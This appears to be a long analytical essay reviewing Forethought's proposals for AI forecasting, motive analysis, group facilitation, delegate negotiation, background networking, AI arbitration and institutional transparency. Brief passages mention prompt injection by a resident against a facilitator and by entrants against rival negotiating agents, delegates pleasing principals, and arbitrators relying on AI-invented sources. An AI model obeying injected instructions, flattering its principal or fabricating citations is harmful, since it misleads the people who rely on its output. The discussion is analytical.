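In the licensing example, the forecasting system might find that governments backed down in 12 of 40 cases in which a company threatened to leave over a new law. The game master could then use a probability of 30% instead of 50%, correcting an error that thousands of extra runs couldn't remove. Forecasters would also learn from the simulations which questions matter, such as whether the regulator will issue its first licence by June. The official could then use the result in June to decide whether to keep trusting the scenario.

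This is a good idea as long as the forecasts come from real cases. If the same model makes the forecasts and acts as game master, its bias will affect both, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The user should also be able to see which numbers are backed by a track record and which came from a story.

### One announcement, three motives

Automated OSINT would let a reader click on any reported action or statement and get about a page on the likely incentives behind it. For example, if a newspaper reported that Halden AI, an invented company, now supports the licensing law because it cares about safety, the reader could click on that statement to read about the company's likely incentives for supporting the law.

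The software starts with a database of facts and earlier inferences about people and organisations. The database records that Halden opposed a similar law two years ago, and that its new model already meets the proposed standard while a smaller rival's doesn't. It also includes a lobbying record showing that Halden asked for an exemption for models already on sale.

The analysis engine then connects these facts to the story and compares possible explanations. Forethought suggests something like this for public controversies, where readers could enter their own starting beliefs. The engine multiplies each starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. For the exemption request, with invented numbers:

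| Explanation | Before | Chance of requesting the exemption | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden is worried about safety | 40% | 10% | 13% |
| Halden wants to hold back rivals | 30% | 60% | 58% |
| Halden fears a stricter law later | 30% | 30% | 29% |

A reader with a higher opinion of Halden might start at 70%, 15% and 15%, and would end up at 34%, 44% and 22%. The two readers still disagree, but they can see that this is because they started with different probabilities.

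Finally, a summariser picks out the few points worth knowing and links each to its source. Forethought would start with a single field, such as geopolitics or advanced technology, and get experts to advise on good practice. An early version could be a newsletter that condenses analysis by human experts.

### What the public record leaves out

The 58% in the table is less reliable than it looks, because the true explanation may be missing. For example, a regulator might have privately threatened to prosecute Halden unless it supported the law. The database doesn't include that threat, so the table would still divide 100% among three wrong explanations. A row for "something else" would better reflect the uncertainty, though nobody knows what probability to give it. Forethought admits that the tool would often be most valuable where people hide the most.

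Companies would also learn to write for the software. Suppose Halden publishes an internal memo full of concern about safety. If a sincere company were three times as likely as a cynical one to have such a memo, the chance that Halden is sincere would rise from 13% to 31%. But once companies know that the tool uses memos, a cynical one will publish its most flattering memo and withhold the rest. Such a memo is then equally likely to come from either kind of company, so the estimate should stay at 13%. A tool that takes documents at face value would raise it anyway, which would favor companies with good public relations.

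AI is already good at some of the research that forecasting requires. De Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, reports that its agent read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's electoral board for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. He estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour, although it still fails on some web pages.

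AI agents are weaker at weighing evidence. When Wang and colleagues traced their agents' mistakes, they found that some had trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements. Others had followed a public consensus that turned out to be wrong, or applied correct evidence to the wrong case. An OSINT tool would face all of these problems. Ye and colleagues found that speculation made forecasts worse, which suggests that the tool should be careful with rumours. Forecasters can eventually check their predictions against the outcome, but analysts explaining why Halden changed its position have no official answer to check against.

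Forethought proposes testing explanations of a company's motives by turning them into predictions. If Halden wants to hold back rivals, it is likely to oppose an amendment that exempts small companies. If it is worried about safety, it is likely to fight to keep the inspections. The software can record these predictions and score them later. Over time, the scores would show which kinds of explanations the software tends to get right, though a company hiding its motives might still behave just as an honest one would.

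Forethought's best guess is that the public would gain on balance, because existing coverage uses public information so poorly. It isn't confident about this and wants someone to stress-test the guess, which seems reasonable for company lobbying, where filings and votes leave records, but much weaker for a secret military plan.

### Why organisations would come first

Forethought expects governments and companies to use these tools before the public does. The best results may take a lot of time and computing power, which few people would spend on a passing question about the news, but a ministry about to pass a law might be willing to pay for 10,000 simulations. This also gives rich or hostile users an early advantage. The public would benefit indirectly at first, for example when a newspaper bases a story on an OSINT report or a search engine adds forecasts to its results.

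To sell a tool to an organisation, builders must find someone there who will risk their reputation on it. A head of planning who brings in a forecasting system may have to tell the minister that a favourite project has a 20% chance of finishing on time. This could hurt the planner's career even if the tool helps the ministry. Forethought therefore advises builders to work out who might champion a tool and what that person would need. Some general models may also be poorly suited to this market, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined to answer some of Wang and colleagues' questions, mostly political ones.

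Forethought thinks adoption will depend on trust, ideally based on a public record of where the tools do well and where they don't. A company could also build its own record by asking the software to predict last year's sales using only the documents the company had at the time, with no access to this year's emails.

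## How would AI help groups find partners and reach agreements?

People can understand their situation well and still fail to act on it together. Forethought worries that they fight over things they could share, and miss deals that would benefit everyone because finding a partner or settling the terms takes too much effort. It also worries that AI developers will take risks none of them wants, because any developer that slowed down alone would fall behind.

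*LLMs as trusted mediators* describes the developers' problem using two laboratories that would both prefer a joint slowdown to a race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each gets 2 if both race and 3 if both slow down. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each laboratory does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2.

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions whether coordinating to slow down is as hard as people assume. Four of the people who seem to be giving in to the race say that AI poses a huge, imminent risk to humanity. If they mean it, winning the race may be worth less to them than the 3 they would get if both laboratories slowed down. If winning were worth 2.5, each laboratory would willingly slow down if it were confident the other would too, so a credible promise would be enough. If it were worth 4, each would still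 be tempted to cheat, so they would also need a way to catch and punish cheating.

Three of Forethought's coordination tools are meant to help people reach agreements: fast facilitation, automated negotiation and background networking. Facilitation has the best evidence, while negotiation faces a mathematical limit that better models can't remove.

### Interviews instead of a meeting

Forethought wants an AI system to find out what a group of 3 to 300 people thinks by interviewing each person when it suits them. This can take much less of people's time than a meeting. If 60 residents of an apartment building each speak for three minutes at a meeting, it lasts three hours and takes up 180 hours of their combined time. Interviewing each resident for ten minutes takes up ten hours in total.

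Say the residents need to replace a failing gas boiler. The software first reads the installers' quotes, the building's accounts and the rules on who has to approve the spending. Then it talks to everyone privately, so that a resident who can't afford a large bill can admit it. It uses the interviews to map the considerations and the points of disagreement, and looks up missing facts, such as which subsidies are available.

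The software also identifies whose knowledge could affect the decision. If one resident is an electrician who thinks the wiring can't support a heat pump, it asks more questions. It then sends round a short summary, proposes a decision or a next step, and revises the proposal as people approve or complain. Choosing a new boiler might take several rounds, though one is probably enough for the colour of the stairwell.

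A resident could try to cheat by lying, or by typing an instruction into the interview that tells the model to count everyone else as a supporter (prompt injection). Forethought thinks transparency may be a sufficient defence, since other people could look for such tricks. But if the neighbours can read the interviews, the resident who can't afford the bill may not say so. Forethought tentatively suggests a separate service that confirms confidential facts without revealing them.

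A cautious builder could begin with software that only prepares for meetings, writing the agenda and listing what people need to discuss in person. Forethought suggests this partly because it leaves decisions with people, who may be uneasy about handing them to an AI.

### The Habermas Machine

Forethought's main evidence that facilitation is feasible is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues ran experiments with 5,734 participants, reported in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). Members of small groups each wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. The machine turned the paragraphs into statements for the whole group, and the participants ranked the statements. They then criticised the top-ranked one, ranked a set of revised statements, and chose between the top statements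 from the two rounds. Each question took about 15 minutes.

The machine runs a simulated election before showing people anything. One language model writes candidate statements, for example 32 of them. A second model reads each person's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the statements. The machine then combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting in which a statement that beats every other one head to head always wins.

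In an invented example, a group of five considers three statements: lower the voting age now, lower it for local elections first, or keep it at 18. The machine predicts that two people would rank them in that order, two would rank them in the opposite order, and the fifth would put local elections first. The local option is only one person's favourite, but it beats each of the others by three votes to two, so the machine picks it. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that this simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how highly people endorsed the results.

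Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to Positive News' *AI mediation tool could help people find common ground*. That is modestly better than the 50% expected by chance. The speed matters more, because the machine took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes. Groups were also less divided after AI mediation, but not after only sharing opinions with one another. The main findings held up in a further sample chosen to match the British population.

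When the machine worked from the original opinions, it weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but after it received the critiques, it gave minorities more than their share. Some groups might want that, for instance to protect the residents who can't pay for a boiler, but the choice should be theirs. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that designers can change the voting rule to give minorities more or less influence.

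A more basic criticism is that the machine is designed for the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe, who notes that Habermas himself didn't want discussion to be organised around reaching consensus. A statement that everybody endorses may leave out what they disagree about. Forethought's design partly addresses this because it maps disagreements as well as looking for agreement.

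People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 1,850 Germans in a survey were, on average, less willing to join a discussion if AI would help run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They didn't see any AI-written statements, so the survey measures first impressions. The British participants judged real output and mostly liked it, but they had already agreed to take part.

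### Can a delegate speak for someone?

The Habermas Machine saves the mediator more time than it saves the participants, who still have to read, write and come back for the next round. AI delegates would save participants' time too. In Forethought's description, a delegate could learn what its principal wants by interviewing them or, with their consent, by extracting their principles from their emails, posts and browsing history. One person could have several delegates for different purposes, and some delegates might represent a whole group or exist only for a single decision.

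In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tested this on a public website where AI delegates deliberate for their users. Each delegate interviews its user and keeps notes. It checks the open discussions at intervals the user sets and joins those it thinks it has good enough notes for. It then writes an opinion on its user's behalf, may propose a statement for the group, and ranks all the proposals. The site picks a winner with the Schulze method and recalculates whenever somebody joins or makes a change. By May 2026, 159 delegates had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions.

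The delegates tended to sound alike. Low and colleagues measured how close in meaning the opinions in a discussion were, with 1 the closest possible. Opinions that delegates wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the delegate had first interviewed its user on that topic. In the worst case, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same few words. Opinions from delegates that users brought in from outside were no more varied, scoring 0.747, though these delegates presumably ran on a wider range of models. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more varied either.

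This suggests that a delegate with little information about the person it represents defaults to the model's own opinion. The evidence isn't conclusive, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who choose to do an interview may hold more unusual views. But this default would be a serious problem for facilitation. If 40 of the 60 residents send delegates that repeat a model's standard view of heat pumps, the facilitator will report a consensus that the residents don't share.

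Habermolt sends each user a weekly email showing the action most likely to have misrepresented them, with a link to correct it. This only protects users who read the email. For anything important, a short interview on the topic itself looks well worth the user's time.

### Renting a shop through delegates

In automated negotiation, each side would have its own delegate, and the delegates would communicate through a neutral mediator. For example, a café owner wants to rent a shop. The café owner's delegate reads the café's accounts, asks a few questions and learns that the owner would pay up to $3,000 a month. The landlord's delegate learns that the landlord would accept $2,600.

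The delegates also gather what else matters to each side. The owner would pay $100 a month more for permission to put tables outside, which costs the landlord nothing. A five-year lease is worth $200 a month to the landlord, and the owner plans to stay that long anyway. Two people haggling over the rent might never mention the tables or the length of the lease. The mediator receives all of this in confidence and searches for a deal that both sides would like, such as $2,750 a month for five years, with tables allowed outside.

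Each delegate takes the proposal back to its principal and explains the trade-offs, including how hard it would be to get more. A delegate should also check with its principal during the bargaining if it isn't sure what they would want on an important point. For example, if the owner has never mentioned how long the café will stay, the delegate should ask before agreeing to five years.

Forethought sees two hard technical problems that are still unsolved: making such systems secure enough for high-stakes deals, and building delegates that serve the real interests of the people they represent instead of just pleasing them. A delegate might, for example, praise a bad lease because the owner loves the shop. Forethought therefore suggests practising on small matters such as the office thermostat.

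AI agents can already handle the mechanics of reaching an agreement. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, an interview from ARIA, the British government's research funding agency, Samuele Marro describes a project in which two agents that didn't trust each other negotiated a contract and wrote it as self-enforcing code. He thinks people don't yet realize how feasible this has become, and he wants to extend it to groups of up to 1,000 agents.

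### Do stronger models get better terms?

Anthropic tried automated negotiation with real goods in *Project Deal* (2026). Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, who each had $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had Opus, a stronger model, and others had the smaller Haiku. Those with Opus got better deals, and those with Haiku didn't seem to notice they were doing worse. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to the prices it got.

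*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in simulated sales of real products such as cars and electronics, with some models consistently getting better prices than others. Some agents also made mistakes that would have cost their users money, such as spending more than the buyer's budget.

Besides a good model, good instructions can also help an agent negotiate. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun et al., 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times. Warm agents did better on every main measure, and dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants used prompt injection against the other side. These results don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's, because competition entrants probably put far more work into their instructions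 than office workers selling old belongings did.

These results support Forethought's fear that expensive negotiation tools will mostly help the rich. If the landlord can afford a better delegate than the café owner, the owner may lose money every month without finding out. A neutral mediator could limit the damage by proposing terms based on what each side wants instead of which delegate argues better, but only if both sides tell it the truth.

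### Why an honest mediator still loses deals

Forethought admits that, because of "impossibility theorems", people will sometimes benefit from misleading the mediator. It hopes for a design in which lying is rarely a good idea, doesn't help much, or helps only in circumstances that are hard to recognise. On LessWrong, a rationality and AI forum, one reader asked for details. The reader understood the theorems to mean that any system for getting people to reveal their true preferences must miss some good deals, and that no other design could miss fewer. In that case, the reader argued, the mediator might as well reward complete honesty and accept the missed deals.

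One of the sketch's authors replied that the central example was the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite published in 1983. It concerns a buyer and a seller who each know what an item is worth to them, but only the likely range of what it is worth to the other. If the ranges overlap and any value within them is possible, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade unless an outsider puts in money or someone has to take part at an expected loss. The theorem applies however intelligent the mediator is, because the buyer and seller may still have an incentive to misstate what the item is worth to them.

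The standard example shows how much they lose. The buyer's value v and the seller's value c are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If they trade whenever v is higher than c, they trade half the time and gain 1/3 on average when they do, so the average gain overall is 1/6.

Now let the mediator arrange a trade whenever v exceeds c by at least t. A buyer with value v then trades with probability v − t. Any buyer could pretend to value the item a little less in order to pay less, so the mediator must leave keener buyers with more profit to keep them honest. These extra profits add up to (v − t)²/2 for a buyer with value v, or (1 − t)³/6 on average across all buyers. Sellers need the same amount. Without outside money, the gains from trade have to cover both:

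(1 − t)²(1 + 2t)/6 ≥ (1 − t)³/3.

The left side is the average gain from the trades that happen. The inequality simplifies to t ≥ 1/4, so the mediator does best by arranging trades only when the values differ by at least 1/4. Putting t = 1/4 into the left side gives 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other self-financing procedure does better. The least valuable trades, about 44% of the worthwhile ones, don't happen. Making them happen would take an average subsidy of 1/6, as much as all the worthwhile trades are worth.

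The café's deal could be one of those that fail. If each side knows only that the other's limit is somewhere between $2,000 and $4,000, a quarter of the range is $500. The owner's limit of $3,000 and the landlord's limit of $2,600 are only $400 apart, so a mediator that considers only the rent has to let the deal fail.

A simpler mediator could ask both sides for their limits and propose the midpoint whenever those limits allow a deal. The table shows the results on the same scale from 0 to 1.

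| What the two sides tell the mediator | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Buyer understates by a third, seller is honest | 0.111 | 0.037 | 0.148 |
| Each exaggerates as much as pays, given that the other does too | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.141 |

Against an honest seller, a buyer can earn a third more by offering only two-thirds of the item's value, which cuts the seller's gain by more than half. If both sides exaggerate, each ends up worse off than if both had been honest. Their combined gain is then 9/64, the same as with a mediator that makes honesty the best strategy but loses some trades. This supports the reader's point that splitting the difference achieves no more than such a mediator when both sides play well.

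### Can bargainers get round the theorem?

In replies on LessWrong, the authors suggested several ways around the theorem, though one author admitted having no theorem to cite for most of them. The first was that the theorem assumes rational bargainers, whereas real people may not bother to lie if the best lie depends on details they can't work out.

In some settings, people are more honest than the theory assumes. In the experiment in *Can Communication Solve the Holdout Problem*, more people revealed the truth when hiding it meant lying to another participant. A procedure that would fail with perfectly selfish people can therefore sometimes beat the one that theory recommends. But *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* finds that people persistently shade their bids. Understating a limit by a third is also an easy calculation, which a capable delegate will do instantly.

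Delegates could weaken the moral barrier too, since the owner never has to lie to the landlord in person. Whether delegates bargain honestly depends largely on what they expect of each other. DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* proposes analysing AI bargaining in terms of the mechanisms that lead AI systems to act as they do, rather than the usual framing of equilibria. If the café's delegate believes that landlords' delegates are always honest, it has a strong reason to exploit them.

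Another suggestion was to rely on reputation. A provider whose delegates take part in a million negotiations has far more to lose from a reputation for lying than a person who rents a shop once, and it could let auditors inspect its software. But even an honest delegate can only pass on what its owner tells it. The owner can lie about their limit, and nobody may ever find out, because a true limit doesn't show up in any record. Relying on reputation can also reward the wrong behaviour, since being known for never giving in is useful to someone who wants a larger share. Wolitzky (2024), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, discusses how people's attempts to win a larger share can waste some of the gains.

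Repeated dealing has stronger support than Forethought's reply implied. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007), Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed that a mediator can recover nearly all the lost gains by combining many similar decisions. If a café and a wholesaler expect to make 100 separate deals, the mediator can require the café to claim to be in the keenest tenth of buyers exactly ten times, in the next tenth ten times, and so on. The café can't claim to be a reluctant buyer in every deal, so it does best to save its low claims for the deals it cares about least.

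This works only if the deals are independent and the mediator knows roughly how the values vary. Without such a rule, repeated deals can make people less honest, because a buyer who admits to being keen may face a higher price next time. The LessWrong reader suggested saving what people reveal and using it in later negotiations, much as lenders use credit scores, but noted that privacy norms discourage this.

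Bargaining over more issues helps if it makes the whole deal more valuable. The lease and the outdoor tables add $300 a month to what the café and the landlord can share. If both sides know this, the mediator needs a gap of only $275 between their rent limits, down from $500. Their actual gap is $400, so the deal goes through. But if they keep the value of these two extras secret, they can lie about it as well as about their rent limits.

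One author also suggested bringing in more parties. This helps in an ordinary market, where a buyer who understates what an item is worth to them may lose it to another buyer, but not when an agreement needs everybody's consent, as a deal to slow the race that Forethought is most worried about would. If a slowdown requires five AI laboratories to sign, each of them can pretend not to care about the risk and demand a concession, and every extra signatory is another chance for the deal to collapse.

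The reply also mentioned claims that the losses are small in practice. The reader skimmed the paper it linked to and objected that it assumed only a few possible values for each side. That assumption matters a lot, because with so few values a mediator can sometimes arrange every worthwhile trade. Suppose the buyer's value is either 0.4 or 1 and the seller's is either 0 or 0.6, all equally likely. The mediator sets a price of 0.5 when both are keen (the buyer's value is 1 and the seller's is 0), 0.7 when only the buyer is, and 0.3 when only the seller is. A keen buyer then expects to gain 0.40 by being honest and only 0.35 by pretending not to be keen. Real limits usually aren't restricted to a few known values. Still, a loss of 16% would be a big improvement wherever people now fail to negotiate at all, and this is probably the best argument for building the tool anyway.

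### Introductions in the background

Parties have to find each other before they can negotiate, which at present takes advertising, conferences or luck. With background networking, an AI helper would keep looking for people its user would benefit from meeting, and tell the user when it found a promising match.

A user could sign up and just give the software access to their posts, searches and chatbot history, or could tell it directly what they are looking for. The software would turn this into a private profile of the user's wishes and skills, and perhaps ask the user about the least certain parts. A shared registry would then match wishes with offers, revealing only enough for each side to decide whether to explore further. If both were interested, other tools could set up a call or begin a negotiation.

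Forethought thinks this is already technically feasible. Narrowing the candidates first makes the number of possible matches manageable. A city of 100,000 people contains about 5 billion pairs, and checking them all with a language model at one cent per pair would cost $50 million. If an ordinary search first picks 50 candidates for each person, the model has only 5 million pairs to check, which would cost $50,000, or 50 cents a person.

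Choosing well among the candidates may be harder. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, describes a simulated market in which AI agents shopped on behalf of customers. Every model tested strongly favored the first proposal it received, so responding quickly was 10 to 30 times as advantageous as making a good offer. A networking tool with this bias would introduce its users to whoever replied first. Designers could reduce the problem by having the tool collect proposals for a day before comparing them.

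Forethought expects people to pay for useful introductions, as they already pay brokers. A new network has little to offer because it has few members, so Forethought suggests starting with a niche such as recruiters, investors or a single online community. It is harder to charge for assembling a group that doesn't exist yet. One solution is a dominant assurance contract, in which an organiser promises a small payment to everyone who signs up if too few others do. A resident who pledges $20 towards a neighbourhood workshop might get back $22 if the plan fails, so pledging is worthwhile even when success looks unlikely.

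### Who may see the wishes?

A tool that records what people want can be misused. A nurse who hopes to start a union could use it to find colleagues with the same hope, but the hospital's managers could use it to find them too. Making these records easy to search would help employers, stalkers and governments with surveillance, while hiding them from everyone would let criminals or companies that want to fix prices find partners unobserved.

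Forethought doesn't know how to resolve this. It suggests some kind of filter that determines who sees which data. An obvious version would reveal two people to each other only if they have the same wish. That stops casual browsing, but a manager could enter a false wish to start a union and see which nurses match. Checking identities and limiting how often a new wish can reveal a name would make this harder, but somebody would have to run these checks and may learn a great deal about everyone. A filter that also looked for price-fixing would have to read the wishes, which the nurse has reason to fear.

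Forethought still thinks careful builders should work on such networks, because it expects companies to build them anyway with less attention to privacy. It also points out that small groups with a clear common interest already find each other fairly easily, and that tyrants have long tried to restrict who can meet whom. A good network might therefore help scattered people more than it helps these small groups.

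Builders would probably be safest starting with a community whose members list only wishes they wouldn't mind their colleagues seeing, such as researchers looking for a co-author. This excludes the union and many other valuable matches, but builders could test whether the introductions are good before asking anyone to trust them with a secret.

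## How would AI enforce agreements and oversee institutions?

Forethought thinks people avoid many good deals because disputes would cost too much to settle or because they couldn't tell whether the other side was cheating. "Arbitrarily easy arbitration" would make disputes cheap to settle, and confidential monitoring would check compliance without exposing secrets. Structured transparency would compare public institutions' claims with their records, and charter tech would check proposed rules for ways to abuse them before anyone adopts them.

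Arbitration is the closest of the four to everyday use, but courts and legislators increasingly insist that a person make the decision.

### Eight months of scaffolding

The lease lets the café put tables outside, which is worth $100 a month to the café's owner. Suppose the landlord puts up scaffolding to repair the front wall and leaves it there for eight months, so the owner loses $800. If arbitration would cost the owner $3,000, they will put up with the scaffolding. The landlord knows this, so the promise about the tables gives the owner little protection.

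In Forethought's design, the software extracts the key terms before anyone signs, has both sides confirm that it has interpreted them correctly, and flags anything unclear. In this example, the lease lets the landlord block the pavement for "necessary repairs" but sets no time limit. The software flags the gap, but both sides are in a hurry and leave the clause unchanged.

When a contract leaves out a term, the adjudicator has to work out what the parties would have agreed. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that AI could recover a term from the rest of a contract with over 90% accuracy, and argues that AI could probably predict many terms the parties never wrote down. Such predictions are less likely to work if the parties left a term out because they disagreed about it.

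When the owner complains, the software collects the lease, the messages and the builders' invoices, and interviews each side privately. The owner's messages suggest that the builders left after two months, but the landlord submits a photograph of them at work, dated month seven. Forethought concedes that current systems can't yet handle conflicting digital evidence about the physical world, and suggests starting with disputes that happen entirely online.

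Suppose the invoices show that the photograph is from month two. The software considers how a court, an ordinary person and each party would see the case, and simulates a debate between these views. It decides that two months of scaffolding was reasonable but six wasn't, so the landlord owes $600. It explains its reasoning, cites precedents and describes what would have changed the result.

The landlord had left a deposit with an escrow service, which holds money until the terms of a deal determine who gets it. The service pays the owner $600 automatically. Forethought would also add a small sanction for evidence that is very likely fraudulent. How small it can be depends on how often the software catches fakes. If an undetected fake saves the landlord $600 and the software catches a share p of fakes, the fine has to exceed

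$600 × (1 − p) ÷ p.

That is $67 if the software catches 90% of fakes, but $1,400 if it catches 30%, which is more than the dispute is worth.

Either side can appeal by paying a small fee to submit more evidence and have the software reconsider in more depth. They can pay a larger fee to bring in a human auditor, and can ultimately take the case to court.

### Can AI judge fairly?

AI models can apply legal rules more consistently than human judges do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had tried on 31 US federal judges. Some versions of the case made the defendant more sympathetic, which swayed the judges a little. GPT-4o ignored how sympathetic the defendant was and followed precedent. In a lecture covered by the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described a further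 test on the difficult question of which jurisdiction's law applies to a case. The human judges reached inconsistent results and made some errors, while the AI models made no errors.

Posner doubts that this makes AI a good judge, because law students are just as rigid and few people would want them as judges. But the café owner and the landlord may well want a judge who simply applies the lease. Posner's other objection, that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision, is harder to answer. A detailed explanation could sound convincing without giving the losing side the real reason it lost.

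In an older test, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave AI models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1 was more than 97% accurate at extracting details such as dates and parties, but the models averaged below 40% on legal substance. Newer models would presumably do better, but the gap is still a useful warning, since a system can find every date in a lease and misjudge whether eight months of scaffolding was necessary.

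A fair arbitrator also shouldn't favour whoever argues better. If the landlord can afford a stronger AI delegate, the landlord's submissions will be better. To test for this, Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, took 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, had AI advocates of varying quality argue both sides, and measured how much an AI judge's decision depended on the advocate. An arbitration service could run this test on its own system and publish the result.

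Forethought also suggests running an AI adjudicator alongside ordinary arbitration and comparing the decisions. Some of those cases should go to two human arbitrators to measure how often people agree with each other. If they agree only 85% of the time, it would be unreasonable to expect the AI to agree with them more often.

### Will a court enforce the award?

Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association has offered a cautious version of the service for two-party construction disputes decided from documents without a hearing, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The association trained the software on its past construction awards. Both parties check whether the software has interpreted their submissions correctly, and a human arbitrator reviews its proposed outcome, revises it if necessary and issues the award.

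The association says this cuts costs by 35–45%. But according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the service hadn't issued any awards by March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. The savings are therefore probably estimates. They also wouldn't be enough for the café owner, whose $3,000 bill would fall to $1,650 at best. As long as a qualified person has to review every case, the cost of that review limits how cheap arbitration can get.

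That person is there partly because an award is worth little if no court will make the loser pay. In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act lets courts overturn awards only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator who exceeded their powers. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) quotes the law professor David Horton, who doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn an award. But another law professor, Amy Schmitz, questions whether courts would enforce an award that no human had signed. The first challenge to an arbitrator's alleged use of ChatGPT, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, didn't settle the matter, because the federal court ruled that it had no jurisdiction.

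On 22 April 2026, a Québec court overturned an arbitration award that had dismissed a claim for about C$1.2 million. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) reports that the court found the arbitrator had relied on sources invented by AI and so had "delegated part of his decision-making power". Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that the fake sources were central to the award, and that the court would not necessarily have annulled it over a minor error or AI help that the arbitrator had checked. The legal ground closely matches one in the New York Convention, the treaty under which most countries enforce each other's arbitration awards, so courts elsewhere may follow.

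California will be stricter from 1 January 2027, when a new law will forbid arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI (Carolino 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*). While it was still a bill, Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* predicted that it would make the American Arbitration Association's tool "virtually unusable". That may be too pessimistic, because the proposed text also said that AI must not replace an arbitrator's independent analysis, which implies that some use is allowed. Forethought's design, which brings people in only on appeal, would be much harder to reconcile with the law. Horton thinks a complete state ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with federal law.

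Escrow avoids some of this for the café owner, who already has the $600. The landlord could sue to get it back, but that would cost far more than $600, so the AI's decision would probably stand whether or not it was right.

### The Post Office and its software

Arbitration can't help people who don't know they have something to dispute because they can't see an institution's records. Structured transparency is meant to help them. Institutions can easily evade freedom of information requests, and public inquiries are slow and expensive.

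Forethought's example is Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu that the British Post Office introduced in 1999. It showed shortfalls at branches where no money was missing. The Post Office made the people who ran the branches pay, and prosecuted hundreds of them. For years it insisted that Horizon was robust and that nobody could alter a branch's accounts remotely, although Fujitsu kept a log of known errors and its staff could alter the accounts. In 2019 a High Court judge ruled that bugs could have caused the shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions.

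In the simpler version of the tool, an oversight body requests an institution's records, AI looks for irregularities and people review the important ones. In the ambitious version, the institution continuously deposits its records in a sealed environment that no human can browse. The software also indexes the institution's press releases, budgets and official filings, compares each claim with the records and investigates mismatches. If a problem looks serious enough and likely enough to be real, the software alerts the overseers to the finding without showing them the underlying files.

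The claim about remote access would have been easy to check, because one support record of an engineer adding a transaction to a branch's accounts would contradict it. The claim that "Horizon is robust" would have been harder to check, since all large systems have bugs. The software would have had to link particular errors to particular branches, then detect that the Post Office was prosecuting people there.

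It might still have failed, because Fujitsu held much of the technical evidence and an overseer who saw only the Post Office's files could have missed it. Someone also has to act on a warning. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that an expert witness from Fujitsu had not told the courts about known bugs, but people who had already been convicted didn't learn of this advice until 2020. Findings should therefore go to an outside body as well as to the institution's managers.

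The Post Office trusted its Horizon software over the people who denied taking the money, and English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. AI that flags officials for possible wrongdoing could do similar harm if people treat the flags as proof.

### Nine out of ten flags are wrong

Suppose an institution deposits 1,000,000 records, of which 1,000 contain real irregularities. The software catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That makes 990 correct flags and 9,990 false alarms, so the share of flags that are right is

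990 ÷ (990 + 9,990) = 990 ÷ 10,980 ≈ 9%.

The software makes few mistakes per record, but good records outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1.

The flags would still be very useful to an inspector. At ten minutes per record, checking them all would take 1,830 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, and would find 990 irregularities. Checking the same number of records at random would find about 11. But if the overseers published every flag, they could ruin the reputation of an institution whose records are 99.9% fine.

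A lower error rate or a second check can fix this, as long as the second check doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first. In the last two rows of the table, the second check keeps 99% of the correct flags.

| Method | Flags | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
| One check that wrongly flags 1% | 10,980 | 9% |
| One check that wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,989 | 50% |
| One check that wrongly flags 0.01% | 1,090 | 91% |
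| The 1% check, then a second that clears 99% of false alarms | 1,080 | 91% |
| The 1% check, then a second that clears half of them | 5,975 | 16% |

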